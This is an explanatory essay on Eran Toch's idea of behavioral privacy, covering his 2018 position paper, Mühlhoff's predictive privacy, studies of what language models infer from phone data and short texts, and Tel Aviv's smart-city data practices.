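# Eran Toch on AI inference and behavioral privacy

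## The theoretical argument: prediction as a loss of privacy

Behavioral privacy is an approach to privacy based on how well others can predict what a person will do. Eran Toch and Yoni Birman proposed it in a short 2018 paper on the threats that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to privacy. Privacy law and privacy technology deal mostly with information that people hand over or that others record about them. Toch and Birman were concerned with unrecorded facts that a computer model infers from other data.

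Toch is an associate professor of engineering at Tel Aviv University, where he heads a laboratory on privacy engineering (building systems that respect privacy) and the interaction between people and AI. From 2015 to 2023 he sat on Israel's Privacy Protection Council, which oversees the national privacy regulator and advises the justice minister. He resigned over the minister's legislation. In Tel Aviv University's *Media coverage of Eran’s resignation from the Council*, he also cited the minister's "systematic disregard" of warnings that the European Union could stop recognizing Israel's data protection as adequate.

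Behavioral data are records of what people do, such as purchases on a supermarket loyalty card, movements, app use and sensor readings. In 2012 it became known that some American retailers used purchase records to find pregnant customers, a case the ethicist Mühlhoff (2021) analyzes in *Predictive privacy*. Once some customers bought baby products, the retailers marked them as expectant parents. They searched those customers' earlier purchases for patterns that other shoppers lacked, then looked for the same patterns in new customers' purchases. The conclusion that a new customer is pregnant is an inference, meaning a fact about her that she did not state, derived from other data.

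Under the legal model of notice and consent, an organization says what data it collects and why, and the person agrees. The customer agreed to a record of her shopping when she signed up for the card, but she did not tell the shop about a pregnancy. Privacy researchers use the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to learn about a person against that person's interest, and the retailer can be one even though it holds the data lawfully.

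### The 2018 position paper

Toch and Birman presented their paper in Singapore in October 2018 at CLaw, a workshop on legal and technical issues in cloud and pervasive computing. The organizers had invited "thought pieces to stimulate debate" alongside technical work, and did not require finished or evaluated systems. The six-page paper argues a position and reports no experiment, so the evidence for its factual premises has to come from elsewhere.

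Toch and Birman (2018), in *Towards behavioral privacy*, observe that organizations increasingly sense and record human behavior and use the records to build models that accurately predict what consumers, employees and citizens will do. They accept that such models are important in many fields, but argue that neither the law nor the available technology adequately recognizes or addresses the ability to infer behavior and traits. They attribute this gap to a shortcoming in existing theories of privacy.

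Many laws sort information by type and give extra protection to the sensitive types. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a critique of exaggerated beliefs about AI inference, lists the United States, the European Union, Canada and China among the places where information types are central to the rules. Such a law gives a shopping list less protection than a medical record, although a retailer may be able to infer a medical fact from the list.

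Technical assessments of privacy, including Toch's own, have often had the same focus on the data that goes in. *The privacy implications of cyber security systems* (2018), a survey he wrote with Daniele Riboni and others, rates security technologies by how much data they expose, how closely they identify individual users, how sensitive the data is and how much control users have. These criteria are sensible, but none measures what the holder of the data could predict. Encryption has a similar weakness. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) points out that cryptography can protect the limits an automated negotiator explicitly discloses, but that an opponent may still infer limits the negotiator kept private.

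A more flexible theory is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and that moving it to another setting can violate those norms. Toch, Wang and Cranor (2012) relied on the theory in *Personalization and privacy*, an earlier survey of systems that tailor content to their users. It fits the case of a health app that sells its records to an insurer better than the supermarket case, where the purchases may never leave the company that recorded them. A defender of the theory can reply that the pregnancy is new information and does not belong in a shop's marketing department. That seems right, but the theory then has to account for facts that first appear during the analysis and that nobody shared in any setting.

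Toch and Birman then point to legal and theoretical frameworks that they think can adequately describe how AI may harm privacy. They do not name the frameworks in their abstract. Mühlhoff reviews several candidates that were in circulation at the time. One was group privacy, associated with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which would give a right to privacy to the groups that an algorithm assembles. Anton Vedder had described a related "categorical privacy" as early as 1999, out of concern that companies judge people by the average features of a group. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. The abstract gives no basis for attributing any one of these to Toch and Birman.

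The paper ends with a technical measure of privacy, which Toch and Birman offer as a way to connect legal and technical thinking about AI. *New paper presented at CLaw*, from Toch's laboratory at Tel Aviv University, describes behavioral privacy as "a measure of the ability of adversaries to predict our future behavior". Privacy in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the adversary, since an employer can easily predict the behavior of someone whom a stranger cannot predict. The definition does not depend on how the adversary got the data or whether the person disclosed anything. A company could therefore follow an honest privacy policy exactly and still reduce its customers' behavioral privacy.

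### An employer's estimate

Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff knows from past years that about 10% of them resign each year. Without other information, it estimates a 10% chance that a particular employee will resign. It then adds commuting records and data from company phones, which show that she has started arriving late on scattered mornings and taking long calls at midday. The employer raises its estimate for her to 60%. She has told nobody at work that she is looking for another job.

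The following arithmetic is an illustration, not Toch and Birman's own measure. By Bayes' rule, the odds after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times as common the evidence is among people who leave as among people who stay. The employer's odds rose from 1:9 to 3:2, so the multiplier is (3/2) ÷ (1/9) = 13.5. Her pattern of late mornings and midday calls must therefore be 13.5 times as common among leavers as among stayers. That number comes from the records of other employees, some of whom resigned and some of whom did not, and the employer cannot get it from her.

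If the new data give 100 of the firm's employees a 60% chance of leaving, and the estimates are sound, 60 of them will leave. The other 40 leavers will be among the remaining 900 employees, about 4.4% of that group. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is zero when an outcome is certain and one bit for the toss of a fair coin.

| | Before the new data | After the new data |
|---|---|---|
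| Estimated chance that this employee resigns | 10% | 60% |
| Employer's uncertainty about this employee | 0.47 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Average uncertainty per employee, whole staff | 0.47 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Correct forecasts, whole staff | 900 of 1,000 | 920 of 1,000 |

The employer is now less certain whether this employee will quit, because 60% is closer to 50% than 10% is. A measure that equated her privacy with the employer's uncertainty about her would therefore show a gain, just when she has most reason to worry. A measure averaged over the whole staff would show a loss, but a small one, because the share of correct forecasts rises only from 90% to 92%. Yet the employer now considers 100 people likely to quit who did not stand out before. Anyone measuring behavioral privacy has to decide whether to count the adversary's certainty, its overall accuracy or the change in its estimate for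 one person, and these can give opposite results.

Toch described a similar harm in *Privacy literacy, legislation top-of-mind at TAU*, an article The Jerusalem Post produced in cooperation with his university. He worried about an employer who checks a candidate's genetic profile, predicts illness and rejects the candidate. But genetic data is itself sensitive, so a law that protects sensitive types of data can cover it. Commuting records look harmless, which makes the resignation case a better test of the 2018 argument.

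The employee may not have lost anything, though. Her plan is still in her head, and the employer has only formed an opinion about it, as people do about each other all the time. An observant manager could have reached the same 60% estimate by noticing her mood. If a guess can take away privacy, ordinary perceptiveness would seem to do so too.

Toch and Birman's definition gives a quick answer because it ties privacy to prediction and leaves out disclosure. Her reason for keeping quiet matters too, since the definition alone may seem to assume the answer. An employer who expects her to leave may pass her over for promotion or leave her out of a long project. The employer doesn't need her confession to do this, and an estimate of 60% may be enough. She kept the secret to avoid such consequences, and the guess can cause them anyway. In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, Mühlhoff similarly extends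 privacy to what an algorithm can guess about a person by comparing them with many others.

The observant manager is a harder case. She knows a few people and sees only what they do in front of her, while the model covers the whole staff and uses records that no manager would have time to read. But this is a difference of degree, and it doesn't show where perceptiveness becomes intrusion. Another difficulty is that the employer can also predict that the employee will come to work on Monday, and nobody minds. The word "adversary" in the laboratory's definition helps a little, because it limits the concern to those who act against a person's interest. Even so, a measure of predictability needs a separate account of which predictions matter.

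### Why inference undermines consent

The usual legal answer to the employee's problem is that she agreed to the terms of the company phone and the commuter scheme. Toch's 2012 survey with Wang and Cranor already contains much of the case against this answer. Toch, Wang and Cranor note that companies often build behavioral profiles with little or no consent from users. The rest of the argument concerns companies that do ask for consent.

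People consent when their data is collected, before the inference exists. The employee may have accepted the phone years before anyone at the firm thought of forecasting resignations. Toch and colleagues observe that sophisticated analysis can derive new facts about users, which can contradict what users understood about the setting in which they gave their data. They divide personalization into collecting data, modeling the user and adapting content, and they place the new predictions of machine learning in the modeling phase. A consent form belongs to the collection phase. Mühlhoff explicitly concludes that a person who consents to the collection of the input data has not consented to the collection of what an analyst derives from it.

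A company could try to repair this with a notice that lists the inferences it intends to make. Mühlhoff favors naming any sensitive attribute that a company will derive, but he explains that a company can weaken such a notice by calling its target an "insurance risk coefficient" when the number in effect stands for the likelihood of developing cancer. Customers will probably find the coefficient less alarming. A notice can also be so broad that it covers every possible inference without informing the reader of any specific one.

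Another difficulty is that the inference depends on other people's data. Toch and colleagues noted that collaborative filtering, the technique behind many recommendation systems, enriches the model of one person with information inferred from others. It predicts what one user will like from the preferences of similar users. Mühlhoff turns this observation into a moral argument. He calls the people whose records train a model "data donors" and thinks most of them do not realize what they are contributing. A promise of anonymity may reassure them, but anonymous records are enough to train a model that exposes someone else, including someone who would have refused to take part. Differential privacy, which hides any one person's contribution to a dataset, does not remove this problem.

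In the resignation example, the employee's consent governs her own commuting and phone records, but not the multiplier of 13.5, which the employer derived from her colleagues' data. Refusing consent could still protect her, because without her records the employer cannot apply the multiplier and its estimate stays at 10%. Dependence on other people's data therefore weakens individual consent without making it useless, and the effect is strongest where the input data is easy to obtain by other means. What one person shares with an app can also affect the privacy of friends and relatives, as *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) illustrates for phone data. Mühlhoff has since concentrated on the trained model itself, which a company can keep and reuse for other purposes. In a 2023 online talk, he called trained models the biggest blind spot (abstract published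 by TU Wien, 2023).

The person also never sees the inference. Mühlhoff makes this point more clearly than the 2012 survey. In the survey, Toch and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's concern that users cannot see the *collection* of data for advertising, and add that people have little control over data that machines gather and analyze automatically. Mühlhoff writes that in many cases no human being learns anything, and a system just treats one person differently from another. The employee who does not get the promotion cannot dispute the 60% estimate because she does not know it exists. Mühlhoff's remedy is to show people the estimate, as a probability, before anyone acts on it.

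Toch has also discussed the subject with wider audiences. In May 2018, a few months before the Singapore workshop, he gave a talk at the Data Science Summit in Tel Aviv called "Artificial Intelligence: A Clear and Present Danger to our Privacy?" Tel Aviv University announced it as an analysis of the relationship between AI and privacy. In July 2023 he appeared on the university's podcast. His summary on the university's site says he discussed how machine learning and related technologies are changing the way people think about personal information and creating new challenges for privacy. Both descriptions are about AI and privacy in general. The full argument against consent combines the 2012 survey with Mühlhoff's later work, and Toch should get credit only for the parts that he and his co-authors wrote.

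### Mühlhoff's predictive privacy

Mühlhoff's own concept, predictive privacy, is the closest relative of behavioral privacy. He describes a predictive system as a function

P_W : D_i ↦ A_i

in which W is a stock of data about many people, D_i is the available data about person i, and A_i is the unknown characteristic of that person. For the employer, W is the record of who resigned in past years and what they did beforehand, D_i is the employee's commuting and phone data, and A_i is the answer to the question whether she will leave.

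Mühlhoff stresses that the function returns probabilities, in this case a 60% chance that she leaves and a 40% chance that she stays. Strictly speaking, this is knowledge about past employees in W, 60% of whom left when their data looked like hers. He uses the word "inference" only for this statistical statement, which is narrower than the ordinary use. The employer crosses what he calls the "prediction gap" when it goes from treating her as 60% likely to leave to treating her as someone who is leaving. Mühlhoff considers this a bet on one outcome at her expense, and an offense against human dignity even when the bet is reasonable.

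By Mühlhoff's definition, an organization violates the predictive privacy of a person or group when it predicts sensitive information about them, against their will or without their knowledge, using data about many other people, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. Sensitive information includes facts about health or politics, but also business quantities such as a risk score if they considerably affect a person's life. He later argued in *Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) that the law should recognize predictive privacy as a protected good and regulate the "prediction power" that platform companies hold over society.

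The two concepts largely overlap, and both recognize a loss of privacy even when nobody has leaked or stolen anything. They differ on what the loss consists of. For Toch and Birman, it is the adversary's ability to predict, so the employee is worse off as soon as the employer can make the estimate, even if the employer never uses it. Mühlhoff's definition requires a decision that affects somebody. He adopts that condition for practical reasons and leaves open whether an inference alone can wrong a person, while noting the philosopher Rima Basu's view that people can be wronged by what others believe about them. The condition avoids the problem of harmless predictions, such as the employee's arrival on Monday, but it does little for someone who wants to stop an organization from building up the ability to predict. Mühlhoff is also more interested in collective duties. He thinks all users share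 responsibility for what companies do with their data, since everyone's data helps to expose everyone else.

Of the 100 employees to whom the model gives a 60% chance of intending to leave, 40 have no such intention. One could object that the employer has learned nothing about these 40, because its belief about them is false. Toch and Birman's definition partly supports this objection. An adversary that is often wrong predicts poorly, and to that extent privacy against it is intact.

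Mühlhoff answers the objection by arguing that a prediction need not be accurate to violate predictive privacy, because inaccurate predictions can equally have adverse effects. The 40 loyal employees miss the same promotions as the 60 who are leaving. He therefore criticizes Michele Loi and Markus Christen's related concept of "inferential privacy", which covers only logically valid inferences about a person's sensitive features. Errors can also be hard to find. In Mühlhoff's example, a court keeps a defendant in prison because software predicts a new crime, so the defendant gets no chance to prove the software wrong. An employer could even cause the resignation it predicted, if an employee who meant to stay leaves after being passed over for promotion.

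This shows that wrong predictions do harm. It is less clear that the harm is a loss of privacy, since one could also call it unfair treatment and deal with it under employment or discrimination law. The best reason to call it a loss of privacy is that the employer made its list by going through the commutes and phone calls of all 100 people, the 40 as well as the 60.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* argues against the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". It attributes this belief to grandiose claims from parts of the AI community and argues that it leaves people resigned and hopeless. Laws that single out sensitive data would be very hard to justify if nearly any data could reveal nearly any trait, but they are easier to justify if many of the claimed inferences do not work. Toch and Birman's case against existing law requires only that some important inferences from ordinary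 data are accurate, which experiments can test.

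## Experiments and user studies: what can be inferred and whether people notice

Toch, Lerner and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing large-scale human mobility data*, surveyed more than 100 papers on what computers can learn and predict from records of where people go. A journal accepted the survey in March 2018, seven months before Toch and Birman presented their position paper at the Singapore workshop.

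### From location traces to routines

A location trace is a list of positions, each with a time. A GPS receiver records a phone's position to within several meters. A phone company's call records usually show only which antenna the phone used when a call or message went through, so they have gaps and locate the phone only to within about a square mile. But call records cover far more people, and the largest set in the survey had 1.6 million users.

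An analyst first looks for stops, the places where a person stayed for a meaningful time. Clustering algorithms group nearby points, so that hundreds of slightly different readings around one house become a single place. A model trained on places whose type the analyst already knows then labels each place as "home," "work" or "shopping." The trace is now a sequence of labels, and repeated sequences are the person's routines.

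Toch and his co-authors explain the last step with the example of a parent who on some days drops the children at school on the way to work and swims on the way home, and on other days swims before work. Once the phone has stopped at the school in the morning, the model can predict a visit to the pool in the evening. Some methods also use other people's movements. For example, a system called WhereNext predicts a person's next stop from the paths that people in the area tend to take.

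The survey also lists studies that used people's movements to infer personal traits, including weight, health status and employment patterns. Toch co-wrote one of these studies in 2010, on the link between people's locations and their online social networks. Toch and colleagues warn that a model of someone's routine, lifestyle and social network creates privacy threats that "go beyond the knowledge of a person's location." Their warning is close to the position paper's argument.

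The survey provides stronger evidence that movements can be predicted than that traits can be inferred. It mentions the trait studies only briefly and does not report how often their predictions were right. One of its few performance figures is a 2011 result that periodic behavior explains 50–70% of human movement and social relationships another 10–30%. Such figures are now mainly of historical interest. Toch and colleagues also note that many of the large datasets came from taxis and social media and contained little information about the people in them. Researchers need that information to check inferences about traits such as health.

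### The PRIVA-SEE study

Each method in the survey uses coordinates to do one task. A large language model can also read calendar entries and, in some versions, photographs. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (September 2026), Sarah Radway and colleagues built PRIVA-SEE, a system to imitate what an advertising company could do with the data that phone apps commonly request. They recruited 465 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants installed the app on their own phones, and the researchers asked them to judge what it inferred about them.

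The app required access to contacts, calendar, photos and location, and, on iPhones, reminders. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, but only the current location and ten photos. It chose photos that were likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, favorites and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret."

One language model then analyzed the text and location data, and another analyzed the photos. The researchers prompted the models for inferences about sensitive subjects, including politics, relationships and medical diagnoses, and for the reasoning behind each one. Next, a model picked the five inferences about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. All this took less than three minutes on average. Participants rated the accuracy of each inference and their comfort with it, and then did the same for the model's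 reasoning.

They rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Of about 2,300 inferences, 198 (8.5%) concerned medical conditions and 61 (2.6%) concerned mental health. These shares include wrong inferences, and they would probably have been lower if the prompts had not asked for sensitive subjects. Location (24.7%) and financial status (17.4%) came up more often.

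Some of the accurate health inferences required little reasoning. One participant's calendar contained the entry "Happy 2 Months on Concerta," and the model inferred that the participant was taking the drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. From an address book entry for an organization called "Pediatric Medical Genetics," it inferred that the user, or someone close to the user, had a child with a genetic condition. The second case is closer to what worried Toch and Birman, because a clinic's number in an address book looks harmless. The model also correctly inferred that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, based on the many members living in the area.

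The study is therefore good evidence that a company with common app permissions can learn sensitive facts that users never meant to tell it. It is weaker evidence about behavioral data in the narrow sense, because PRIVA-SEE had no movement history, purchase records or logs of app use, and much of its input was text users had written for themselves.

The accuracy figures also depend on participants' judgment, and some statements were easy to agree with. About 24% of the inferences referred to the user "or someone close to" the user, and such a claim is more likely to be true than one about the user alone. Radway and colleagues did not ask participants to rate inferences made about a stranger, a comparison that would have shown how many statements fit almost anyone.

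The researchers argue that their system's inferences are often more accurate and more specific than those of traditional advertising technology. They compare their results with a 2019 study by Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield, in which major data brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy on gender and age brackets. The comparison is loose because the brokers' figure is for fixed characteristics, while PRIVA-SEE could select the five statements it had the best grounds for, and no broker profiled the same 465 people. The researchers also claim that a real company could do better than PRIVA-SEE. This is easier to accept, since their two models were free to download, dated from 2024 and ran on eight processors.

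#### Errors and other people

Wrong assumptions about income were the most common error, accounting for a third of the inaccuracies that participants explained. The model tended to infer that someone who lived in a rich area was rich. The sample probably made this worse, since 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. Another 18.7% of the inaccuracies were mistakes about time, such as treating a past involvement as a current one.

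In 11.9% of the inaccuracies, the model attributed a correct fact to the wrong person. For example, it inferred from photos of someone standing next to a horse that the user had a personal connection to the animal, but the person in the photos was the user's daughter. Radway and colleagues call these errors "accurate-adjacent" because an advertiser can still use them. A riding equipment shop, for instance, would probably benefit from reaching the parent.

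Many inferences were directly about other people. About 10% concerned a family member or a relationship, and 2.2% concerned a child. The model used a calendar entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound" to work out that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. Other inferences concerned a relative's cancer and a named person's regular doses of Ozempic. After an inference about a link to addiction recovery, one participant did not want an app to reveal which friends were in recovery. None of these relatives and friends had installed the app or agreed to anything.

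Participants were more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones. They were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, but with only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person with very little money worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the model's high estimate of their income. A measure of privacy that counts only how well an adversary predicts would treat the accurate inferences as the greater loss, contrary to how participants felt. Sensitivity explains part of the pattern. When participants disliked an accurate inference, they cited its private or sensitive subject as a reason in 65.3% of cases, and many of the accurate inferences they accepted were about things such as a job already on LinkedIn.

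### Whether people can anticipate an inference

Participants in the PRIVA-SEE study saw the inferences without first guessing what they would be, but *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to guess. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. The study showed 240 people in the United States short texts in the style of online comments. Each text allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth or current location. In one text, the writer had just turned 30 and mentioned that people showed more respect when the writer drove them around. The model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

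Each participant read four texts and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a model would be able to infer each of the eight attributes. A rating of "likely" or "very likely" for the right attribute counted as correct, so someone who chose ratings at random would be correct 40% of the time. Participants averaged 48%. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%, well below chance. Only 8% recognized the right attribute in all four texts, while 14% missed it every time. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

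This score has a weakness, because a participant who suspected everything would get 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted score for each text,

score = ½ × (T + N/7)

in which T is 1 if the participant recognized the right attribute and 0 otherwise, and N is how many of the other seven attributes the participant correctly rated as unlikely or very unlikely. The average was 0.58. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.4 for random answers and describe it as 45% better. But a participant who simply answered "unlikely" every time would get ½ × (0 + 7/7) = 0.5, and so would one who always answered "likely." Compared with these simple strategies, the participants' advantage is small.

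Participants both underestimated and overestimated what the model could infer. Depending on the text, between 5% and 57% of them expected it to infer an attribute that it could not. They knew that something in the text might reveal personal information about the writer, but often could not say what. The survey had also told them to look for risks, whereas people chatting with an AI system normally get no such prompt.

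The texts limit what the study can show. They came from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic texts that other researchers generated because real conversations rarely come with verified facts about the writer. In one text the writer was proud of finally learning to sort laundry, and the "correct" inference was that the writer was single. A participant who saw no connection between laundry and marriage could be right about real people and still be marked wrong. The study measures how well people anticipate a model's guesses, but not how often those guesses would be true outside the collection.

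### Trying to block an inference

Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference while keeping the meaning. They tested the new versions with a language model. Participants' rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT's rewrites, produced with the same information and a simple prompt, blocked it in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information from messages to chatbots, blocked it in 24% of cases when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with more general terms. The Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of texts in which it found anything to remove.

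The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see which strategies worked. Some rewrites combined several.

| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Share that blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 37% |
| Deleting words | 41 | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 24 | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 12 | 58% |

The success rates are higher than 28% because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of effective and ineffective rewrites. The differences among the last four strategies mean little with so few cases. The gap between them and paraphrasing is more convincing, and it exists because most paraphrases changed the wording but kept the clue.

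For example, one text said that an MBA had opened doors in the writer's career and personal life. A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" hid the writer's education. Another deleted the reference to a career but kept "MBA," and the model still inferred the writer's education. More careful edits can also leave clues. In a text about a ghost in a Munich palace, ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace," but the executed monarch and the ornate halls still pointed to Munich. A participant hid the location by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot," changing the monarch to a man and dropping "ornate." In another text, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member," but the model still guessed that the writer was married.

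These results depend on the model used to infer the attributes. The study dates from mid-2025, and a stronger model could probably recover some attributes from the rewrites that hid them then.

### Noticing harm in a conversation

Toch has also studied how people perceive harm from chatbots. His laboratory's announcement, *Honorable Mention at MuC 2026*, reports an award for "Beyond Manipulation: How Users Perceive Harmful AI Chatbot Interactions," a short paper he wrote with Vanessa Budde. The paper does not measure what a model can infer about users. Users can see flattery or pressure in a chatbot's replies, but an inference about their health may not appear in any reply, so their skill at spotting flattery or pressure is little evidence of whether they would notice such an inference.

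Noticing may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on software that detects manipulation by chatbots, cites earlier findings that people who recognize a manipulative design still report that it influences them. Those findings are about manipulation too, but they are a reason for caution about any remedy that relies on awareness.

### Showing people what a model can infer

If people cannot anticipate inferences, a company or a phone could show them what might be inferred. Radway and colleagues recommend that phone operating systems let users preview the inferences an app could make before they grant it access, ideally with a model that runs on the phone. Android's standard request names the data an app wants but gives no reason. Apple requires a reason, but developers mostly use it to describe the benefits of sharing. The researchers also want systems to ask for consent to sensitive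 inferences separately from consent to data access. This would answer one objection to notice and consent, that people agree before the inference exists.

Their own experiment gives the idea some support. Participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their data, before and after using PRIVA-SEE. Comfort fell for all four types of data. The researchers estimate that, for a participant whose ratings of the inferences were average, the odds of a higher comfort rating fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for calendars, 52% for location and 40% for contacts. Comfort fell most among people who disliked what they saw. Radway and colleagues add that it fell most when the inferences were also accurate, but their estimate of that effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero for three of the four data types.

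In a final optional question, 52% reported that they would change how they grant permissions and 28% that they would not. Thirteen participants were more willing to share than before. Participants made these statements of intent within minutes of seeing the inferences, to researchers who obviously cared about privacy. The study had no comparison group that read an ordinary privacy warning, and it cannot show whether anyone later changed a setting.

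The rewriting experiment suggests that a preview would have to show people which of their words or records revealed an inference, as well as naming it. Wang and colleagues told participants which attribute was at risk, and 72% of the rewrites still failed. PRIVA-SEE also displayed the model's reasoning, which helps, and Wang and colleagues suggest that tools point out the revealing words. Phone permissions are an easier case than text, because someone who dislikes an inference from their photos can refuse access to the photos without having to find what revealed it, though they may have to give up a feature they want.

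A preview also shows only what one model can infer today. A company may keep the data and analyze it later with a better model, or combine it with records that were never on the phone. The system can also warn people only about data collected through their own phones. Shoppers don't see a permission request at a supermarket checkout, and the sister-in-law whose pregnancy appeared in someone else's calendar would not see the preview either.

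Within those limits, the proposal seems worth trying, because a specific statement about one's own life is much harder to ignore than a general privacy policy. It still needs testing, but the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show previews to one group of phone users and standard permission requests to another, then compare which permissions each group has left on a few months later.

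## Deployed systems: Tel Aviv and the smart city

Notice and consent are hard to apply in a smart city, meaning a city that uses sensors, digital services and data analysis to run and plan its services. People walk past street cameras without the kind of permission request that a phone shows before an app reads their calendar, and a person who objects to a camera may have no other way to get to work. A city government also holds records on schooling, parking, welfare and security. Residents who accepted each kind of record separately may never have expected anyone to combine them.

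Toch has studied these problems mainly in Tel Aviv, often with Tali Hatuka, an architect and planner at his university. *Digitization processes at the neighborhood scale* (Hatuka and Elhanan, 2024) summarizes two flows of urban data that Hatuka and Toch described in 2017. Authorities collect data from above in the name of public safety, and residents share data with each other through social networks.

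### Tel Aviv in 2016

In *International Case Studies of Smart Cities*, Toch and Feder (2016) examined Tel Aviv for the Inter-American Development Bank, which wanted lessons for other cities. They interviewed municipal officials and analyzed the city's budget. Their report is mostly about providing good services cheaply, and on the whole they admired what they found.

The city's main project was Digi-Tel, a residents' club that began in 2011. More than 110,000 people had joined by 2016, about 30% of the population by the report's estimate. The club's database held each member's gender, age, address and interests, such as pets, children or sports, as well as marital status if the member gave it. Rules matched the database with a list of events, so a member might hear about repairs on their street, cheap theater tickets for that evening or story time for children aged 5 to 8 at a nearby library.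 Some rules ran automatically, while officials set others by hand, and each department decided which groups to notify.

The municipality also had around 600 security cameras and planned to have about 1,000. Software analyzed the video and alerted an operator when it detected a situation the security department had defined in advance, such as vandalism. During an incident, the police could stream video from more than 3,000 cameras, some of them in private venues.

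No single database or control room covered all this. The municipality, the police and the transport ministry each ran their own centers, but the city received welfare data from government ministries and crime data from the police, and it gave law enforcement complete access to its surveillance system. Toch and Feder count the poor integration among the city's main weaknesses because it duplicated staff and left gaps in the data. In light of Toch's later work on prediction, it also protected privacy, since an analyst who cannot join two databases can infer less from them. The case study does not discuss this trade-off.

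The case study's discussion of privacy is mainly about procedure. Before installing a camera, the municipality or the police had to review the risks to privacy, especially for minors, and hold a public hearing. A committee that included legal staff then made the decision. The city's lawyers also checked requests to publish municipal data. Legal restrictions kept the city from using the same cameras for both security and traffic. Yet a startup was already testing software that searched the security cameras' video for empty parking spaces, which shows how easily installed cameras can be put to a second use.

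These procedures govern the collection and publication of data, but not what the city may infer from data it already holds. The case study documents little such inference about individuals. For example, a member who lists children as an interest has told the city about them, so the city can send a notice about story time without inferring anything. The following table compares the uses that Toch and Feder report with inferences the same data could support if the city kept it for each person. The inferences in the last column are illustrative, and nothing in the case study indicates that the city made them.

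| Data | Documented use | Inference the data could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Digi-Tel profiles | Matching members with notices | A separation or a new baby, from changes to a profile |
| Messages that members open | Measuring engagement with the service | Money trouble, from repeated interest in discounts |
| Security video | Detecting events such as vandalism | A person's daily routine, from repeated sightings |
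| License plates at municipal parking lots | Managing entry and exit | The days on which someone works in the city center |

The city also mapped people who might need help in an emergency, such as elderly people living alone. This use is harder to classify because Toch and Feder do not explain whether officials copied the information from welfare records or inferred it by combining databases. The purpose was clearly good, but the map would also be useful to a burglar.

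The club has since become more specialized. Donio and Toch (2025), in *Neighborhood Disparities in Smart City Service Adoption*, mention separate services for dog owners and for families with young children. Tel Aviv Municipality's undated *Smart City* page still describes DigiTel as a source of individually tailored, location-specific information, and advertises a MiniDigi card for parents of babies. Joining such a service reveals a fact about the household even without any data analysis. The membership and camera figures above are for 2016 and should not be taken as current.

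### The 2018 policy guide

In October 2018, Toch published a Hebrew guide for Israeli cities with Hatuka, the legal scholar Michael Birnhack and the doctoral student Hadas Zur. The guide, *The Digital City* (Hatuka, Birnhack and colleagues, 2018), draws on 40 interviews with senior people in local and central government and technology companies, and on a telephone survey in Tel Aviv. It describes "smart city" as a marketing term and advises using it with great caution, if at all.

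The guide comes closer than the 2016 case study to addressing concerns about inference. Hatuka and colleagues warn that cities can now cross-reference data from different sources, build personal profiles of residents and pass the information to companies or other authorities. The data may cover a family's health and finances, use of trash bins or behavior in public. They also fear that officials will use data for new purposes and that people with access will abuse it.

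They found that officials knew about privacy law but tended to reduce privacy to information security, meaning the prevention of leaks. Many interviewees thought people already had no privacy in daily life, so one more source of data hardly mattered. According to the guide, privacy law also restricts what a city may collect, so even a perfectly secure database can violate it.

Hatuka and colleagues acknowledge that a city has no real way to inform everyone who moves through a public space and get their consent. They say it therefore needs legal authority and a proper purpose, and must not intrude more than that purpose requires. When officials deal with residents directly, such as when issuing a resident card, they should ask for explicit consent. But this counts as consent only if residents can refuse without harm. If a city let parents register a child for school only after they accepted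 a data-collecting card, their agreement would not be free. An entertainment event for dog owners is different because people can easily do without it.

The guide recommends that cities carry out a privacy assessment before designing any new system. The city should define the system's purpose, collect only the data that the purpose requires and look for less intrusive alternatives. For example, it could gather statistics from the start instead of collecting names and removing them later, or use cameras that record blurred images. Each city should appoint a senior privacy officer with legal and technical knowledge. Residents should be able to see and correct their data, and to have it deleted when the city no longer needs it.

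The rule of minimal collection can apply to a service Digi-Tel already offered, a reminder to register a child for school. The guide does not include this example. To reach parents before the deadline, the city needs a phone number or email address and the year the child starts school, plus a home address if the message names the local school. It does not need the parents' marital status, their hobbies or a record of the messages they open. It would be less intrusive to send the reminder to every member, or to let parents request it by entering only the year. The city could delete the request once registration closes. Parents who never joined Digi-Tel would still need an equally good way to register.

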